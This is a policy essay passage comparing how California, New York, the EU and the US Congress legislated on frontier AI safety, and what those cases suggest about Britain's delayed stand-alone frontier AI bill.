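Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, first tried to regulate frontier AI in 2024 with his bill SB 1047. It would have required developers of very expensive models to test them for catastrophic dangers and be able to shut them down, and it would have let the state sue if a model caused a disaster. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it amid industry opposition, as Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) recounts. One of Newsom's reasons counted against stand-alone frontier laws in general. He wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

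After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to work out how the state should regulate frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Wiener then wrote a lighter bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier safety legislation in the United States.

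California's SB 53 covers developers' internal use of their own models, which the known outline of the British bill left out. Large developers must send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from that use, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office, which keeps the reports confidential.

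California legislators removed a good deal from the bill to get it passed. They struck out a requirement for independent audits every year from 2030. A California Legislature analysis lists other late changes, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and the loss of whistleblower protection for contractors. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of that revenue, while the EU could fine the same company up to $600 million.

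California's SB 1047 and SB 53 were both stand-alone bills by the same author, so being stand-alone can't explain why Governor Newsom vetoed one and signed the other. SB 53 probably succeeded because it imposed lighter duties and followed advice that Newsom had asked for.

The votes on California's SB 53 suggest less enthusiasm than people sometimes claim. The state senate passed the bill by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May 2025, and the Assembly by 45 to 7 that September, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). But the bill mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster for researchers when the senate voted in May. Wiener added the disclosure duties in July, after that unanimous vote. The final Act kept the computing cluster, so it was not purely about frontier risk, and universities had a reason to support it.

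Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. So a frontier AI law can evidently have organised supporters even without victims. Britain has such groups too, ControlAI above all, but no legislator like Scott Wiener to work with them. An ordinary member of the California legislature can write a bill, lose, write another and see it through to a final vote. In Britain a backbencher like Alex Sobel gets a ten-minute speech and then needs the government's help. Only cabinet ministers could have been the policy entrepreneur for a British frontier law, and Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham moved or sacked both ministers responsible for it.

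### How New York and the EU got there

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path to SB 53. The legislature's version would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined a developer's fault somewhat more narrowly than California's bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the proposed New York text required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, a limit that SB 53 lacks.

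Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet signed the bill in October 2025, when MultiState (2025) suggested that matching laws in two large states would be harder for the federal government to override. She signed it that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the bill close to SB 53. Both governors accepted a stand-alone frontier law but insisted on a weaker one than their legislatures had first passed.

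The EU added its frontier AI rules to a bill it had already proposed for other purposes. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 was mostly a product safety law for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and it barely covered general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, while the bill was still under negotiation, and legislators added a chapter on these models.

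In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the EU AI Act's proposed binding rules for frontier models with voluntary codes, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. Blocking a proposal outright takes at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population. The three had well over 40%, so they needed only one ally. They would have lost little by blocking a separate frontier law, but blocking the AI Act would have meant losing two and a half years of work on its other provisions. The binding rules survived in the deal reached that December. This is the best foreign evidence for including frontier rules in a broader AI law, though nobody can be sure that a separate proposal would have failed.

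The EU's AI Act also shows that one law can cover both copyright and frontier safety. It requires every maker of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with copyright law and to publish a summary of its training material. Peter Kyle wanted a similar law in 2025, but his bill would also have had to set the basic rule on mining copyright works. The EU had done that in 2019, when it let companies mine them unless the owner opted out, so the AI Act only had to help enforce an existing rule.

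In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, which had been the core of the original bill, without changing the start date for the frontier duties. A combined law can get frontier rules through the legislature, but it doesn't guarantee that its other rules will take effect at the same time.

### Congress splits its own bill

American federal politicians have recently tried both approaches. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It also covered the workforce, education, research and cybersecurity.

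House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Industry groups, unions and civil society organisations also opposed it, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The most disputed part of the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Supporters of separate laws would expect a combined bill like this one to draw such broad opposition.

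Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan took out the frontier provisions and introduced them alone as the FRONTIER Act, the opposite of what Kyle had done. The bill had three sponsors from each party. The announcement by Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), lists independent audits, risk management plans and incident reporting among the bill's requirements. One Republican sponsor, Scott Franklin, praised it for covering only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models", which is almost exactly the wording of Labour's manifesto. A Democratic sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, called it imperfect but wanted a bill that could "actually pass this Congress".

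Splitting the bill improved its reception. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation judged the new version an improvement that still needed critical changes. But the split did not move the bill forward, and in September it was still waiting in the House committees that had received it on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

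US senators were meanwhile negotiating a tougher draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate than before but saw no quick route to a law.

These proposals could replace the laws that California and New York have passed. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, and the FRONTIER Act would replace their rules on catastrophic risk with a single national standard. Donald Trump had already ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute, whereas Congress can override one.

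The override also makes it hard to call any of these federal bills purely about safety. Developers who dislike audits might accept them in exchange for one set of rules instead of fifty. A British minister can't offer that trade, because Britain has no local AI laws to override. The nearest equivalent would be accepting American or European test results, which the Tony Blair Institute proposed in its 2024 paper to spare companies repeated tests.

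### Explanations that have nothing to do with separation

Perhaps ministers held back because the companies are foreign, and the form of the bill hardly mattered. Britain, unlike California, can't regulate OpenAI and Anthropic at their headquarters. But the EU has also regulated developers that are mostly American. Its market is several times the size of Britain's, so companies have more to lose by leaving, which may partly explain why the EU has legislated and Britain hasn't.

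The companies' location can't by itself explain why Labour changed its mind, because they were already abroad when the party made its promise in 2024. The Tony Blair Institute warned ministers in its paper that September to be realistic about Britain's power over them.

Dependence on the United States became a bigger constraint after Trump won the presidency in November 2024, and of the rival explanations it fits the timing of the delay best. But it doesn't explain why the King's Speech of July 2024, when Joe Biden was still president, didn't include a frontier AI bill. Anyone who accepts this explanation also has to explain why Britain has been willing to keep enforcing the Online Safety Act over American objections.

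A stand-alone frontier law may also be more exposed to American pressure. Nearly all the companies it covered would be American, which would make it a much more obvious target for the White House than a clause about water companies' AI agents.

Changes of minister explain some episodes, particularly the lapse of the testing plan in Starmer's last months. But the Online Safety Act became law despite more changes of leadership than the frontier bill has had, and Kyle spent 14 months as science secretary without publishing any of the frontier bill. Turnover does most damage to a bill that nobody outside the department is defending, so the effect of turnover here partly supports the case against a stand-alone law.

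AISI's voluntary tests may also have made it easier for ministers to put off a law, because they could truthfully say that the state was already examining most of the leading models. Matt Hancock could make no similar claim about online safety in 2018, when most of the companies invited to talks stayed away. If the tests did have this effect, ministers should have become keener on a law when the voluntary system failed. They did propose the cyber clause within weeks of Anthropic releasing Mythos 5.1 without a British test. Yet Reynolds still rejected compulsory testing in December. By then, ministers were afraid to disturb the voluntary system they had relied on in place of a law.

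Comfort with voluntary promises can't fully explain the delay either, since California legislated when the same companies had made the same promises. Ritchie raises another problem with relying on goodwill. If AISI warns a company about a new danger and the company releases the model anyway, the warning could help somebody sue the company for negligence. Companies may therefore become less willing to hear AISI's findings as models grow more dangerous.

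### How much can one unfinished case prove?

Britain is a single case, and it isn't over. Ministers could still pass a short bill before the election due by August 2029. If they did so in 2028, it would have taken four years from the manifesto, two fewer than the Online Safety Act took from green paper to Royal Assent, and the delay would look ordinary. Without a text, it is also hard to know who would oppose the bill. Meta or Google might have fought it hard once they saw the clauses, so Britain hasn't really tested the claim that a narrow law has fewer opponents. The foreign examples are also biased, because laws that pass are easier to find than bills that fail in committee.

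A single case can still disprove a general rule. California has shown that a stand-alone frontier law can pass without a disaster or identifiable victims. The veto of SB 1047 and the eleven wasted months in Britain show that keeping a law separate isn't enough to pass it. The EU has shown that frontier rules can survive inside a very large combined law. These conclusions, and the finding that the merger with copyright lengthened the British delay, don't depend on what Parliament does next.

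Claims about what would have happened are much weaker. The record can't show that ministers would have passed the short bill if they had left copyright out, or that they would have fought for the law if a frontier model had already caused British deaths. Ritchie predicted in 2026 that every year until 2029 would bring an AI incident that drew more public attention than Mythos. November's attack on the Department for Work and Pensions was arguably the first.
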